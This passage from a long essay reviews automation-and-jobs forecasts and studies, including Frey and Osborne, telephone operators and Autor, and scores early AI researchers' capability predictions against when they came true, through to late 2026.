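A panel of the National Academy of Sciences made the same argument about the United States in its 1987 report, *Technology and Employment*. In the chapter *Findings*, the panel noted that productivity growth over the previous decade had been well below its post-war average, so technological change did not appear to have sped up. Employers had displaced more than a million experienced workers a year between 1979 and 1983, but the panel blamed this more on imports, the strong dollar and weak demand abroad than on technology.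 It thought American companies would lose more jobs by adopting new technology too slowly than by adopting it quickly.

The panel concluded that recent and foreseeable technology would not significantly raise total unemployment, though some workers would face painful adjustments. This forecast has held up well. Unemployment was 6.2% in 1987, rose to 7.5% after the next recession and fell to 4% by 2000. The panel's view of skills looks weaker. It did not expect technology by itself to change the overall level of skill that jobs required, but Bishop and Carter soon found that employment had shifted strongly towards skilled occupations during the 1980s. They suspected that computers and the trade deficit were partly responsible.

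### Frey and Osborne's 47%

The best-known estimate of the 2010s was that 47% of American jobs were at high risk of automation. It came from *The Future of Employment* (2013), by the economist Carl Benedikt Frey and the machine-learning specialist Michael Osborne, both at the University of Oxford.

They began with descriptions of 702 occupations from a US government database. At a workshop in Oxford, they and a group of machine-learning researchers labelled 70 of these by hand as automatable or not. An occupation counted as automatable if computer-controlled equipment of the day could do all of its tasks, given enough data. They labelled only the occupations they felt most confident about.

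Next, Frey and Osborne chose nine characteristics that they thought made work hard to automate, such as manual dexterity, originality, persuasion and caring for others. They trained a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples, to predict the 70 labels from these characteristics. They used it to estimate the probability that each of the 702 occupations was automatable. They called occupations above 70% high risk, and these employed 47% of American workers.

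They tested the classifier by hiding some of the labels, and it recovered them well. But this shows only that the program could reproduce the experts' judgments. If the experts had misjudged what machines would be able to do, the program would have reproduced their mistakes too. Some of its results were strange, including a 98% probability of automation for fashion models. The cut-off also matters, because delivery drivers, at 69%, were left out entirely but would have counted in full at 71%.

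Frey and Osborne's 47% was the share of jobs they thought could be automated, though many people took it as a forecast of job losses. They wrote that these jobs were potentially automatable "over some unspecified number of years, perhaps a decade or two". They did not estimate how many of those jobs employers would actually automate, which would also depend on wages, regulation and public resistance.

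Even as an estimate of what machines could do, the number depends heavily on the method. In 2016 Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn used a survey of individual workers' tasks instead of assuming that everyone in an occupation did the same job. They estimated that 9% of American jobs were at high risk of automation. Many people in supposedly automatable occupations also spent time working in groups or dealing with customers face to face.

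Some of the occupations that Frey and Osborne rated at high risk of automation have since shrunk, while others have grown. They gave telemarketers a 99% probability, and the number of telemarketers in the United States fell by more than half between 2012 and 2023. Bank tellers, at 98%, declined by about a third. But the number of accountants and auditors, at 94%, grew by about a fifth, and the number of heavy-truck drivers, at 79%, grew by about a quarter. Total employment rose from 144 million in 2013 to 161 million in 2023, and unemployment fell from 7.4% to 3.6%. MIT's *2020 Final Report*, by a task force on automation, found that neither the world nor the labour market had changed radically, and that companies had repeatedly postponed their deadlines for new technology.

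Estimates of automation risk seem to contain some information about which jobs will grow. Alexandre Georgieff and Anna Milanez of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, checked a later version of such estimates in 21 countries. Between 2012 and 2019, employment grew by 6% in high-risk occupations and by 18% in low-risk ones. This difference may have other causes, such as trade or ageing populations, and the effects of each are hard to separate. A report published by the Bureau of Labor Statistics concludes that researchers still lack the data to fully understand how new technologies affect the labour market.

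Frey and Osborne's two decades end in 2033, so their claim about capability could still prove right. Even if it does, we will need separate evidence to know how many of the 47% have lost their jobs.

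## Studies of what particular machines did to workers

### What national totals hide

Between 1920 and 1930 the number of operators in the American telephone industry rose from about 135,000 to 182,000, even though telephone companies were replacing operators with machines. By 1930 nearly a third of the telephones in the Bell system, the dominant network, had dials. These figures come from *Answering the Call of Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2024). Cities that switched to dials lost operator jobs, but the national total still rose because the fast-growing network needed more operators overall.

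Totals can also overstate the effect of machines, as they did in the early 1930s because spending had collapsed.

To find the effect of a machine, a researcher has to estimate what would have happened without it. That requires comparing places that got the machine with similar places that did not. The reason only some places got it must also be unrelated to how their job markets were going to develop.

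Comparing towns that adopt a machine with towns that don't leaves out any gain that all towns share. Suppose a machine cuts employment by 5% in the towns that adopt it, while cheaper goods raise employment by 1% everywhere. Employment then falls by 4% in adopting towns and rises by 1% in the others, and the comparison correctly shows a gap of five percentage points. If half of all workers live in adopting towns, national employment falls by 1.5%, but applying the five-point gap to half the country would give a fall of 2.5%.

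### Cheap electricity in concrete plants

In the 1930s cheaper electricity gave factories a reason to replace hand work with motors. Morin's *The Labor Market Consequences of Technology Adoption* measured how this affected plants that made concrete products.

Morin used each state's reliance on coal for power in 1927 as an instrument, meaning a variable that shifts the price of electricity but should have no other effect on jobs in the plants studied. States that relied on coal started with more expensive electricity, but their prices fell faster. Coal-fired stations captured only about 25% of the energy in their fuel, and engineers were raising that share with higher steam pressures, while hydroelectric stations already captured about 90% of the energy in falling water and could be improved very little.

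Concrete suits this method because it is heavy and some of it hardens within hours, so plants locate near their customers rather than near cheap power. Morin digitised census returns and matched 630 plants that appeared in both 1929 and 1935, with an average of 13 workers each.

Where electricity became cheaper, concrete plants installed more electric horsepower per worker and produced more per worker. They also cut their prices but did not sell detectably more, so they needed fewer workers. In a summary of the work, Morin (2016) attributes 15% of the fall in employment to cheaper electricity.

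That figure seems to come from an estimate that a fall in electricity prices larger by one standard deviation, a common measure of spread, lowered employment by about 0.15 standard deviations. The estimate measures how far electricity prices account for differences between plants, not whether 15% of the industry's lost jobs would have survived without cheap power.

The Depression also made the effect larger. Morin split the counties by how badly the slump had hit them and found that cheaper electricity clearly reduced employment only in the harder-hit half. In the other half, plants bought more electrical machinery, but the effect on jobs was not statistically significant. Morin therefore regards the average estimate as an upper bound for normal times.

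It is also unclear whether the result holds for the economy as a whole. Concrete relied on electricity about as much as the typical manufacturing industry, so other industries may well have had similar losses. But builders who paid less for concrete had more to spend on other things, and any jobs this created would not appear in records of concrete plants. Most of the concrete workers Morin could trace to 1940 had changed occupations, becoming salesmen, truck drivers, farmers or business owners.

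Two more studies suggest that the state of the economy affects what happens to displaced workers. In preliminary work on the 1920s, when jobs were plentiful, Morin found that workers displaced by electrical machinery moved into better-paid jobs. During the Depression, according to Boone and Wilse-Samson, mechanised farms shed workers, many of whom ended up in subsistence farming or other low-productivity farm work.

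### The telephone operators

A telephone operator connected each call by plugging a wire into a switchboard. With a dial telephone, callers set switches at the exchange by turning the dial, so local calls needed no operator. Inventors had dial systems working in the 1890s, but AT&T, which owned the Bell system, began recommending them for large cities only in 1917 and did not finish converting its network until 1978.

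Most small and medium-sized cities, however, switched all at once, in a few minutes. Feigenbaum and Gross collected the dates from company archives and more than 26,000 newspaper pages. They compared 261 cities that switched by 1940 with almost 2,600 that did not. The timing was partly accidental. For example, Lawrence, Massachusetts, switched in December 1924, while Lowell, a similar manufacturing town ten miles away, waited until March 1939.

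After a city adopted mechanical call switching, the number of young women working there as telephone operators immediately fell by 50% to 80%. AT&T's engineers had projected in 1917 that the machines would eliminate up to 80% of operator jobs in large cities, so their projection for this occupation was roughly right.

Feigenbaum and Gross followed operators from one census to the next to learn what happened to the women who lost these jobs. Most women changed their names when they married, so the researchers used family trees that genealogists had put online. They traced about 27,000 operators over ten years and compared them with working women of similar age and background from the same neighbourhoods.

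Operators in cities that switched were 8 percentage points less likely to be operators ten years later, a drop of about a third. Those over 25 were about 7 points less likely to be working at all. Among the women who still worked, the switch raised the chance of having moved to a lower-paying occupation by about 10 points. The women who had made a career of operating lost the most. The average effects would probably be larger if so many operators had not left anyway, since annual turnover was as high as 40%.

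Young women who entered the job market afterwards did much better. Their employment rate changed by an estimated 0.03 percentage points, although the machines had removed operator jobs equal to 0.66 points. Among young women with jobs, the share working as operators fell by 1.5 points, but the share in restaurant work rose by 0.8 points and the share in secretarial work by 0.5, which offset most of that decline. The youngest women more often went into restaurant work, which paid less.

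The margin of error in these results is wide enough that a fall in employment as large as the loss of operator jobs is possible, though unlikely. Feigenbaum and Gross also found no clear fall in wages, but they cannot rule out a change of 10% in either direction.

Most of the growth in secretarial jobs came in local industries that had not employed secretaries or typists before. A doctor might hire a stenographer to take notes on patients, for example. Feigenbaum and Gross suggest that such employers had wanted these workers all along but could not compete with the telephone company for them. Cheaper calls do not explain why other employers hired these women, since telephone companies usually raised their rates after a switch.

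This adjustment did not happen everywhere. In the cities where the start of the Depression was most severe, young women's employment fell after the switch. The women in the study were also white and American-born, and were looking for work while offices were expanding. People with fewer options might not have found new work as easily.

### From one trade to the whole economy

Neither study measures the effect of machines on total employment. Alexopoulos and Cohen's study of new technical books comes closer because it can include jobs created elsewhere in the economy. They estimated that new car technology accounted for almost 20% of the variation in the unemployment rate over six years, and new electrical technology for about 12%. Both technologies tended to lower unemployment.

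Electrical technology therefore seems to have reduced employment in concrete plants while increasing it in the economy as a whole. The findings are compatible because the losses were in plants that bought motors, while the gains could be in any industry. However, they rest on slightly different measures, since Morin studied cheaper power, while books on electrical technology also cover telecommunications, which created new industries. The combined measure of all new technology explained only a small part of the variation in employment, so the evidence that technology in general created jobs is weaker.

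Warnings about particular trades were often right. Telephone operators, concrete workers and machinists did lose work to machines, and so did people who sold ice for keeping food cold. Haustein (2025), in *Melting Opportunities*, estimates that electric refrigerators made ice sellers about 11 percentage points more likely to leave the business. The forecasters went wrong when they added up such losses and concluded that total employment would fall. The new jobs were in other places and industries, and often went to different people. A forecaster who looked only at telephone exchanges would have missed new jobs such as stenographer in a doctor's office.

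### How often a whole occupation disappears

In *How Computer Automation Affects Occupations*, the economist James Bessen (2016) checked what had become by 2010 of the 271 detailed occupations in the 1950 US census. He could attribute the disappearance of only one, the elevator operator, largely to automation. According to Fox News' *Machines have only completely stolen one US occupation since 1950*, another 32 disappeared because demand for them fell, as with boarding-house keepers, and five because their technology became obsolete, as with telegraph operators.

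This result is striking, but an occupation that lost 95% of its workers would still count as a survivor. The count also separates automation from obsolescence, a distinction that may not have mattered to telegraph operators who lost their jobs to newer technology. The result is good evidence against forecasts that machines would soon take over entire occupations, but we can learn little from it about how many people lost their jobs.

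Bessen's explanation is that most automation is partial. Machines take over some tasks, the product becomes cheaper, and people may then buy enough of it to keep all the workers employed. In the nineteenth century, machines eliminated 98% of the labour needed to weave a yard of cloth, yet the number of weavers grew, which required output to rise more than fiftyfold.

Bessen also examined computers after 1980. Occupations that used them more grew faster, by about 1.7% a year at the average level of use. But occupations grew more slowly when other workers in the same industry used computers, as happened to typesetters when graphic designers began laying out pages themselves. The net gain was only about 0.45% a year. These are correlations, and employers may have bought more computers for occupations that were already growing.

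### Why the remaining work became more valuable

In *Why Are There Still So Many Jobs?* (2015), David Autor, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, explains why replacing people in some tasks can raise demand for them in others. He observes that most work combines several tasks, all of which have to go well. He uses the economist Michael Kremer's O-ring model, named after the cheap rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger.

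Suppose a product sells for $100, but only if three steps all succeed, and each step is done by a different worker who gets it right 80% of the time. The expected value is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × $100, or about $51. Training the third worker to succeed 90% of the time adds $6.40. If machines make the first two steps perfect, the same training adds $10, so the employer has more reason to pay for a careful worker at the third step.

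Bank tellers are Autor's main example. Between 1988 and 2004, cash machines helped reduce the number of tellers per branch by more than a third. But this made branches cheaper to run, and deregulation made it easier to open them, so the number of urban branches rose by over 40%. Tellers spent less time counting cash and more time selling loans and credit cards. The number of tellers rose from about 500,000 in 1980 to 550,000 in 2010. It later fell, which suggests that these changes protected tellers' jobs only temporarily.

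Autor thinks some workers lose from automation. A construction worker who can use a shovel but not an excavator will probably earn less as excavators spread. Even when workers' tasks become more valuable, their pay may rise little if many other people can do the same work. Demand also varies between products. As farms become more productive, families spend a smaller share of their income on food, but they can spend the savings on restaurants, haircuts or medical care.

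Total demand has so far kept up with rising productivity. Autor calculates that an average American worker in 2015 could have earned the average income of 1915 by working about 17 weeks a year, but few people chose to do so.

Some of this demand has gone to kinds of work that did not exist before. *New Frontiers* (Autor, Chin, Salomons and Seegmiller, 2024) compared lists of job titles across eight decades and found that about 60% of American workers in 2018 were in job specialties introduced since 1940. New titles appeared more often where inventions made workers' output more useful, and less often where inventions automated their tasks. A new title can describe fairly familiar work, as "medical stenographer" did, so the 60% overstates how much the tasks changed. The study also found that the job-destroying effect of automation has grown stronger since about 1980, while the job-creating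 effect of other inventions has not.

### What the explanation assumes

The usual explanation for why the loss of trades did not lead to a general loss of work is that demand rose and new tasks appeared. These create work for people only if people can do something better or more cheaply than machines.

Rising demand can preserve jobs only while some of the work still needs people. When machines did 98% of the weaving, a fiftyfold rise in output could keep every weaver employed. At 99% it would have taken a hundredfold rise, and at 100% no increase in demand would have helped. This last case applied to elevator operators, since more riders meant more elevators but no more operators. The O-ring argument also fails when machines do all the work, because a careful worker adds nothing if a machine performs the third step perfectly too.

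New tasks have the same weakness, since they create jobs only if employers have people do them. Women who might have become telephone operators became typists and waitresses instead, because a telephone switch could not type a letter or serve a meal. Word processors later replaced many typists, but by then other office jobs were growing. People could keep moving to other work because each machine did only a few things, and decades usually passed before another machine could do the work they had moved to.

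A machine that could take over most existing tasks, and learn new ones as quickly as people could, would remove this option. People might still be relatively better at some tasks, or customers might prefer a human waiter, but the comparison with horses in the 1960s debate showed why such work might not pay a living wage. The studies above don't show what such a machine would do to employment, because none of them examined one.

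Autor recognised that past experience could not settle the question. He was optimistic in 2015 partly because machines were still so poor at tasks requiring flexibility, judgement and common sense, and this has to be checked again as machines improve.

In *Testing the Automation Revolution Hypothesis* (2020), Keller Scholl and Robin Hanson examined whether machines had begun to take over different kinds of work. They used 1,505 expert ratings of how automated 832 American job types were between 1999 and 2019, and looked for job features that predicted the ratings. The 25 best features explained about 55% of the variation. They were mostly what one would expect from older kinds of automation, and their predictive power did not change over the twenty years. If computers had started to automate a new kind of work, different features should have become important.

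Scholl and Hanson also found no unusual changes in pay or employment in jobs that became more automated. This fits Bessen's view that partial automation often leaves jobs in place, although errors in the ratings would make a real effect harder to detect. Hanson thinks the results support his wider doubts that an automation revolution is imminent. They are good evidence that none had begun by 2019, but the ratings end before large language models came into general use.

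## What early AI researchers predicted, and when it happened

Each machine in those studies did only a few things. From the 1950s, some AI researchers expected a machine that could do nearly everything a human mind can do, and several gave dates. Most of these predictions are capability claims, which are easier to score than predictions about jobs because a judge only has to decide when a machine first did what the researcher predicted.

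### Simon and Newell's ten years

Herbert Simon and Allen Newell announced the most famous set of predictions on 14 November 1957, at a banquet of the Operations Research Society of America. Simon gave the talk, but the content was the work of both men, according to the abstract of Simon and Newell (1958), in *Heuristic Problem Solving*. They predicted that within ten years:

- a digital computer would be the world chess champion, unless the rules barred it
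- a digital computer would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem
- a digital computer would write music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value
- psychologists would express most of their theories as computer programs, or as "qualitative statements about the characteristics of computer programs"

Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) reprints much of the talk but cuts off the end of the fourth prediction, stopping at "qualitative statements". The omission matters because the shortened prediction was already close to true in 1957, when many psychological theories were qualitative statements of some kind. *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (Dreyfus, 1965), a sceptical report on the field, gives the full wording.

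Simon and Newell had some grounds for optimism. Their program, the Logic Theorist, proved 38 of 52 theorems from *Principia Mathematica*, a work on the logical foundations of mathematics. It used heuristics, rules of thumb for finding promising steps without trying every possibility. Other programs played checkers fairly well or designed small electric motors. Simon thought heuristics would also work on vaguer problems, such as drafting a company's sick-leave policy, though he warned that there were still very few successful examples.

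Newell and Simon expected a computer to beat the world chess champion within 10 years, but it took 40. Dividing the actual time by the predicted time gives a simple measure of the error, in this case 4. Dreyfus reports that the program they had written with J. C. Shaw lost to a ten-year-old novice in 35 moves in October 1960. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. The reasoning behind the prediction was even further off. Muehlhauser (2016) quotes a history of the field saying that early researchers believed mastering chess would mean reaching the core of human intellect. Deep Blue, which could only play chess, mastered it by examining about 200 million positions a second.

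When the theorem prediction came true depends on what counts as important. In 1996 William McCune's program EQP proved the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem that had been open since the 1930s. The proof answered a narrow question about which equations define Boolean algebra, so calling it important is generous. By a stricter standard, the prediction came true in May 2026, when OpenAI published an AI system's counterexample to the unit distance conjecture, which had been open since 1946. Many mathematicians considered this the most significant AI result up to then, according to The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems, and mathematicians have mixed feelings*. A week later, human researchers used the counterexample's main technique to disprove another major conjecture.

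By late 2026, nobody could reasonably deny that Simon and Newell's prediction had come true, even on a strict reading. In October, OpenAI released results on 372 open problems, 63% of them full solutions (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026, *On mass-produced math*). On 20 November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with internal Claude models, settled the Riemann hypothesis, arguably the most famous open problem in mathematics (djbinder, 2026, *Quantifying the mathocalypse*). Alpöge guided part of that work, so OpenAI's results fit Simon and Newell's wording better. The ratio of actual to predicted time is about 6.9 for the strict date and 3.9 for the lenient one.

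By then some forecasters were predicting advances too late instead of too early. A week before the Riemann hypothesis was proved, they still expected a proof in 2035, according to a comment by the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky quoted in thezvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*. The mathematician Timothy Gowers had been more careful in 2000, when he predicted that computers would completely revolutionise pure mathematics sometime in the next century.

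It is almost impossible to say when the prediction about music came true. In the same talk, Simon mentioned that a computer called ILLIAC was composing music and that "a competent judge" found the result aesthetically interesting, so a lenient reader could say the prediction had nearly come true already. In 1997 an audience at the University of Oregon mistook a piece by David Cope's program EMI for real Bach. But the audience was not a panel of critics, and the program was imitating a composer whom critics already admired.

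The prediction about psychology has not come true. Researchers now widely use computer models to study memory, language and vision, but most psychological theories are still not about programs.

### "Any work that a man can do"

In 1960 Simon wrote that machines would be capable "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". The sentence comes from a passage on comparative advantage, in which he listed work that people would keep, including operating earth-moving equipment, some kinds of problem solving, and services that depend on meeting customers face to face. People often quote it, though, as a forecast that machines would soon replace everyone.

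Muehlhauser concludes from this passage that Simon may not have been talking about human-level AI, but that seems too generous. Comparative advantage applies even when machines are better at everything, as in Simon's own comparison of bookkeepers and stenographers. Simon also distinguished the two claims, writing that machines would "technologically" be able to do any work, while "economically" people would keep some of it. The context corrects the popular reading of his claim about automation's effects, but it doesn't weaken his claim about what machines would be able to do.

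People did keep those kinds of jobs in 1980, though they would have kept them without any intelligent machines. The claim about what machines would be able to do was badly wrong. Even in late 2026, no machine can do all the work a person can, partly because robots still struggle with much manual labour.

### Good's moving date

The British mathematician I. J. Good gave at least four dates for the arrival of what he later called an ultraintelligent machine, one that could "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still, and Good expected an "explosion" in science to follow.

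In 1959 I. J. Good guessed that a "really useful artificial brain" would take 20 years, "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", which gives a range from 1972 to 1989. The guess assumed that people would build one within a century, which he thought more likely than not. In 1962 he estimated that the intelligence explosion would come in 1978 and put the cost between $50 million and $5 billion. In 1965 he thought an ultraintelligent machine would probably arrive before the end of the century, and in 1970 he expected it in about 1994, give or take ten years.

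Between 1962 and 1970, Good postponed his predicted date by 16 years, twice the time that had passed. He deserves credit for stating his uncertainty, which few others did. In 1959 he allowed for an error of a factor of 1.5, but the true factor is at least 3.3 unless "really useful artificial brain" means something much weaker than he seems to have intended. Even if today's language models count, which would put the date at about 2023, the factor is 3.2.

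### Minsky and the *Life* article

Marvin Minsky of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology said in 1961 that machines "may" surpass people in general intelligence "within our lifetime". He died in 2016, before any machine had done so, but because he said "may", the prediction can't be judged wrong. By 1967 he was convinced that within a generation "few compartments of intellect will remain outside the machine's realm", and that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved".

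If a generation is 25 to 30 years, the prediction should have come true between 1992 and 1997, but it was plainly false then. By late 2026, AI systems were proving theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for over a century, and a reasonable judge could accept the part about compartments of intellect. That would make the ratio a little over 2.

Minsky probably never made the prediction most often attributed to him. In a November 1970 *Life* article about Shakey, a robot at the Stanford Research Institute, Brad Darrach quoted him as saying that "in from three to eight years" there would be a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being. If the quotation were genuine, the ratio of actual to predicted time would be at least 7.

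Minsky vehemently denied it when the article appeared and wrote a long rebuttal, according to histories of the field that Muehlhauser consulted. Bert Raphael, who had spent a lot of time with Darrach for the article, said that many of its quotations were imaginary or completely out of context. Darrach also misspelled the name of the robot, Shakey, called Alan Turing "Ronald", and imagined Shakey exploring the Moon for months, although at the time it could barely get down a straight corridor.

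It is less clear what Minsky did believe in 1970. He later said he had agreed with his colleague John McCarthy, who reportedly expected an intelligent system in four to four hundred years. A range that wide is very hard to get wrong. The earliest source Muehlhauser found for Minsky endorsing it is also from 1981, after the early optimism had visibly failed.

### How late the predictions were

Researchers also made shorter-term predictions, some of which Dreyfus recorded. In August 1957 Reifler, who worked on machine translation, expected a device within about two years that could read a whole page at a glance. In 1959 Yehoshua Bar-Hillel cited estimates of five years for a reliable and versatile print reader. In 1976 Ray Kurzweil's company introduced a machine that read ordinary printed type aloud. Herbert Gelernter, who had written a program that proved geometry theorems, wrote in 1960 that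 hardly any expert would dispute that machines would be proving interesting theorems in number theory in three years.

For predictions that have not come true, the ratio in the table is a minimum based on the time that had passed by 2026.

| Prediction | Made | Predicted date | Actual date | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reifler: page reader | 1957 | 1959 | 1976 | About 9 |
| Simon and Newell: chess champion | 1957 | 1967 | 1997 | 4 |
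| Simon and Newell: important theorem | 1957 | 1967 | 2026 (lenient: 1996) | 6.9 (3.9) |
| Simon and Newell: valued music | 1957 | 1967 | Disputed | – |
| Simon and Newell: psychology as programs | 1957 | 1967 | Not yet | Over 6.9 |
| Bar-Hillel: print reader | 1959 | 1964 | 1976 | 3.4 |
| Good: useful artificial brain | 1959 | 1979 | Not yet (lenient: 2023) | Over 3.3 (3.2) |
| Gelernter: number theory | 1960 | 1963 | 2026 | 22 |
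| Simon: any work a man can do | 1960 | 1980 | Not yet | Over 3.3 |
| Good: explosion in science | 1962 | 1978 | Not yet | Over 4 |
| Good: ultraintelligent machine | 1965 | By 2000 | Not yet | Over 1.7 |
| Minsky: few compartments left | 1967 | 1992–1997 | Arguably 2026 | 2.0–2.4 |
| Good: ultraintelligent machine | 1970 | 1994 | Not yet | Over 2.3 |

Every prediction with a clear outcome came true late, and most took more than three times as long as predicted. This ratio depends heavily on how far ahead the forecaster was looking. Gelernter's is the highest mainly because he allowed only three years. If he had said thirty, his prediction would still have been 36 years too early, but the ratio would have been 2.2.

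It would also be a mistake to multiply the timescale of a current forecast by the average of these ratios, because people remember these predictions for having failed, and critics such as Dreyfus and Bar-Hillel went looking for failures. Nobody made a similar list of doubts that turned out to be wrong, though there were some. Gelernter recalled that the dominant opinion in 1957 was that his geometry program would not exist by 1960, but it did.

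### What other researchers expected

A few famous researchers may also be unrepresentative of the field. Muehlhauser notes that the vast majority of early AI publications give no date for human-level AI, and that optimists may have been more eager to write about the subject.

The first survey of experts took place in 1972. Donald Michie, a British AI researcher, reported the answers of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or close to machine intelligence. Of these, 27% expected computers with adult human-level intelligence within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years, and 42% later than that.

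The first group's predictions had failed by 1992 and the second group's by 2022, so well over half of the respondents were too optimistic. However, they were much less wrong than Simon or Good. If the second group's answers were spread evenly over its thirty years, the median date was about 2014, which implies a ratio of at least 1.3, lower than any in the table. The survey came after some of the early disappointments. It did not ask how confident respondents were, so nobody can check whether their confidence was justified.

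A year later, *Forecasting and assessing the impact of artificial intelligence on society* (Firschein, Fischler and colleagues, 1973) described machines as still far from the complexity of human thought. It reported a Delphi survey in which AI experts estimated when various hypothetical products would exist as prototypes and when they would be on sale. Asking for both dates was better than asking for one, because it separated predictions about capability from predictions closer to adoption.

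### Dreyfus and the other sceptics

The best-known sceptic was the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus. According to Brey (2001), RAND hired him through his brother Stuart, who worked there, to evaluate its AI research, which Newell and Simon led. Dreyfus thought AI research repeatedly went from dramatic early success to large promises and then to stagnation. In translation, for instance, researchers had quickly built a mechanical dictionary, but after ten years and about $16 million of government money, they still could not make a program choose the right word from context.

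He argued that the early successes came from tasks that a machine could do by "counting out", or working through the possibilities one by one. In checkers, a program could look up to twenty moves ahead. In chess, the possibilities multiply much faster. If each player has about 30 legal moves, there are 900 ways to play the next two moves, 810,000 for four and 729 million for six. Researchers had tried to reduce these numbers with heuristics, but every one they tried either threw out good moves or left too many to examine.

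Human players look at fewer than a hundred positions before a move. Dreyfus pointed to a transcript in which a player first notices that a rook is undefended, and only then starts to calculate. Newell and Simon would have said that the player had searched for the rook unconsciously. Dreyfus asked why, if unconscious search was so fast and accurate, the player would then switch to slow conscious calculation. He thought people instead took in the whole board at the edge of their attention, which he called fringe consciousness.

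He thought programs also lacked two other abilities. The first was telling what is essential in a problem from what is accidental. Newell and Simon had studied a student who, during a logic exercise, realised that an earlier step was a mistake and went back to correct it. They admitted that nothing in their program corresponded to this. The second was tolerating ambiguity, which people do whenever they understand a sentence from its context. In Bar-Hillel's well-known example, "the box was in the pen", a reader has to know that a writing pen is too small to hold a box.

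Dreyfus concluded that programmers could handle only two of four types of intelligent activity. He thought significant progress on the other two would have to wait for "computers of an entirely different sort", of which the human brain was the only known example.

AI researchers reacted angrily to Dreyfus. Seymour Papert, Minsky's colleague, wrote in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* that there was "nothing but muddle" in Dreyfus's explanation of why machines could play checkers but not chess. Papert had a point about chess, since Dreyfus had written in 1965 that no program could play even amateur chess, and a program from Papert's university beat Dreyfus in 1967.

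Muehlhauser expected to side with the researchers but changed his mind after reading Dreyfus's report. He thinks Dreyfus's criticisms of 1960s AI methods were largely correct, and for roughly the right reasons. Heuristic search did not lead to human-level AI, and by the mid-1970s most AI researchers had accepted that the problem was far harder than they had thought. Muehlhauser admits that he read the report knowing how the next fifty years had turned out, and that Dreyfus might have seemed less convincing at the time.

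Dreyfus's report has aged much worse as a guide to what computers would eventually do. Deep Blue beat the world chess champion by counting out, without needing fringe consciousness. AlphaZero, a 2017 program, came closer to what Dreyfus had described. It learned from its own games which moves were worth examining, and played better than the strongest conventional program while examining roughly a thousandth as many positions. Language models now routinely work out what "pen" means from context. As for seeing what is essential in a problem, Alpöge credits Claude with one of the most surprising steps in the proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

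All of these programs run on digital computers. Muehlhauser defends Dreyfus by pointing out that by "digital computer" he often meant one programmed with the methods of his day. This defense holds for much of the argument, but not for the claim that progress required a different sort of computer, because the main change was in the programming. In a later essay, Dreyfus and his brother contrast a school of AI based on logic and problem solving with another that imitated neurons and relied on learning and statistics. The systems that passed most of the limits Dreyfus had named came from the second school.

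Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, has a better record than either Dreyfus or the optimists. In 1961 he suggested that recognising patterns and translating languages might need a machine in which no single component had a simple job and only groups of components did something describable. This describes modern neural networks well, although Shannon expected such a machine to require a new type of computer. In 1963 he wrote that he did not expect spectacular results from simulated neurons in the next decade or two. He thought machines smarter than people were "a long way in the future", if they came at all.

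Other sceptics had weaker arguments or made fewer claims. The librarian Mortimer Taube argued in 1961 that computers could not translate because translation needs intuition, but later programs disproved this. When Minsky offered to bet John Pierce, a research director at Bell Labs, that a properly programmed computer of the day could read print faster than a person, Pierce asked how long he would have to wait and whether he would live to see it. Computers could read print before Pierce died in 2002, but they were not the model Minsky had in mind.

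Muehlhauser tried to estimate whom he would have believed. He thinks he might well have accepted the optimists' view after fewer than 15 hours of study, mostly spent talking to them, but would probably have ended up closer to Shannon and Pierce after more than 40 hours.

### Is human-level AI always twenty years away?

A common joke is that human-level AI has been twenty years away since the 1950s. The main support for this claim comes from Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala, who in 2012 analysed a database of 95 predictions and found that dates 15 to 25 years ahead were the most common. The research group AI Impacts later published a revised version of the database.

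The early optimists fit the pattern quite well. Simon said 20 years in 1960, and Good gave dates 20, 16 and 24 years away in 1959, 1962 and 1970. But in the 1972 survey, 42% of the computer scientists expected to wait more than 50 years. The collection that Muehlhauser examined includes only three individual predictions of human-level AI from between 1971 and 1992, two by the roboticist Hans Moravec and one by the AI researcher David Waltz. All three were based on comparing trends in computing power with estimates of the brain's. The excitement of the early 1980s was mostly about expert systems rather than human-level AI.

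Muehlhauser found that about 70% of the 65 individual forecasts in this collection came from three narrow groups. The earliest AI scientists made five, a close-knit circle of futurists that formed in the 1990s made 18, and people whom the blogger Alexander Kruel interviewed in 2011 and 2012 made 23. Contractors for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, had assembled the original list. Yudkowsky belonged to the futurist circle, and most of Kruel's interviews appeared on a website the institute had created. Researchers with different contacts might have found quite different forecasts, so patterns in this collection are weak evidence about what experts in general believed.

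Many of these forecasts also cannot count as failures yet. Someone who told Kruel in 2012 that human-level AI was 15 to 25 years away predicted it would arrive between 2027 and 2037.

A forecaster who always predicts human-level AI in 20 years may be reasonable. If it has a 3.4% chance of arriving in any given year, then every year it hasn't arrived, there is still about a 50% chance that it will within the next 20 years. But someone who believed this in 1959 should have expected only about a 10% chance that it would not have arrived by 2026. The early optimists may have been unlucky, but they were more likely too confident.

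## AI funding booms, AI winters and the hype cycle model

Early optimism about AI attracted funding, some of which later disappeared. Researchers call a period in which the field loses funding and interest an AI winter. The usual chronology, including Wikipedia's, has one from 1974 to 1980 and another from 1987 to 1993. Historians disagree about whether the first winter happened, and the two episodes had quite different causes, which makes it harder to infer from them that the present boom will also end in a winter.

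### Machine translation and the ALPAC report

Machine translation lost its funding first. In April 1964 the US Defense Department, the National Science Foundation and the Central Intelligence Agency jointly set up the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) to review about ten years of work that they had funded. Its chairman was John Pierce, the sceptic to whom Minsky had offered a bet about reading machines. Its report (ALPAC, 1966) put the cost so far at about $20 million. Hutchins (1996), in *ALPAC*, thinks $12–13 million is closer, because the committee's total included computer equipment and research that had little to do with translation.

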